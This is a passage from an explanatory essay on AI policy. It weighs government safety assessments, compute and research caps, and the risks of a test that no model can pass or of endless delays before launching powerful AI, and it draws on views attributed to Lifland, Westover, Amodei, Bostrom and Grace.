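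Assessors don't always give in to pressure. METR told Anthropic that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. But METR's verdict didn't halt a training run worth billions of dollars, and an evaluator with the power to do so would face much more pressure. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves.

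The rule could also discourage the measurements it depends on. Westover worries that companies would avoid releasing models, or running them on tasks where they might misbehave, which would leave people knowing less about what the newest systems can do. Amodei proposes compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, which would partly address this problem. To find undeclared models, inspectors would still need the verified accounts of computing power that Lifland proposes.

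Westover would begin with limits that don't require anyone to judge safety. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, stop using models made after January 2026 for that purpose, or cut their spending on computing power for research to zero or to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. While these limits were in place, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban that lasts until people know how to build powerful AI safely.

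This plan only postpones the problem of criteria, because somebody would still have to decide when that science was good enough. But a flawed test is much less dangerous when it is added to a cap than when it replaces one. A single false pass lets a company continue at full speed if the safety case is the only restraint, but the company still has to move slowly if the other limits stay in force whatever the assessors decide.

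The opposite failure is a test that nothing can pass. Westover lists this as a problem, though a lesser one, because a very long pause could delay the benefits of AI and let an adversary build it first. One online commenter doubted that any safety case would be as reliable as the calculations made before the first atomic test, which showed that the explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. If governments demanded that standard, they might never allow a launch. The commenter expected them to also weigh the benefits of launching, as they would under Bostrom's rule.

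Officials might also keep finding reasons to wait after a system had met reasonable criteria. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who decides to go in but balks at the cold water each time. The people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait, and by the launch date they may have been replaced by others with the same reasons. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body free to choose the date.

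Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long halt unlikely, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Grace compares those who worry about one to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. If so, a company might pass the test and find that nobody would pay for the next training run. That could well slow AI for some years, but proof that superintelligence was safe would give investors a strong reason to return.

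A legislature could keep a halt from becoming permanent through neglect by giving it an expiry date and voting on whether to renew it. But this would bring back the main weakness of a fixed date, because developers could resume after a failed vote however dangerous their systems were.
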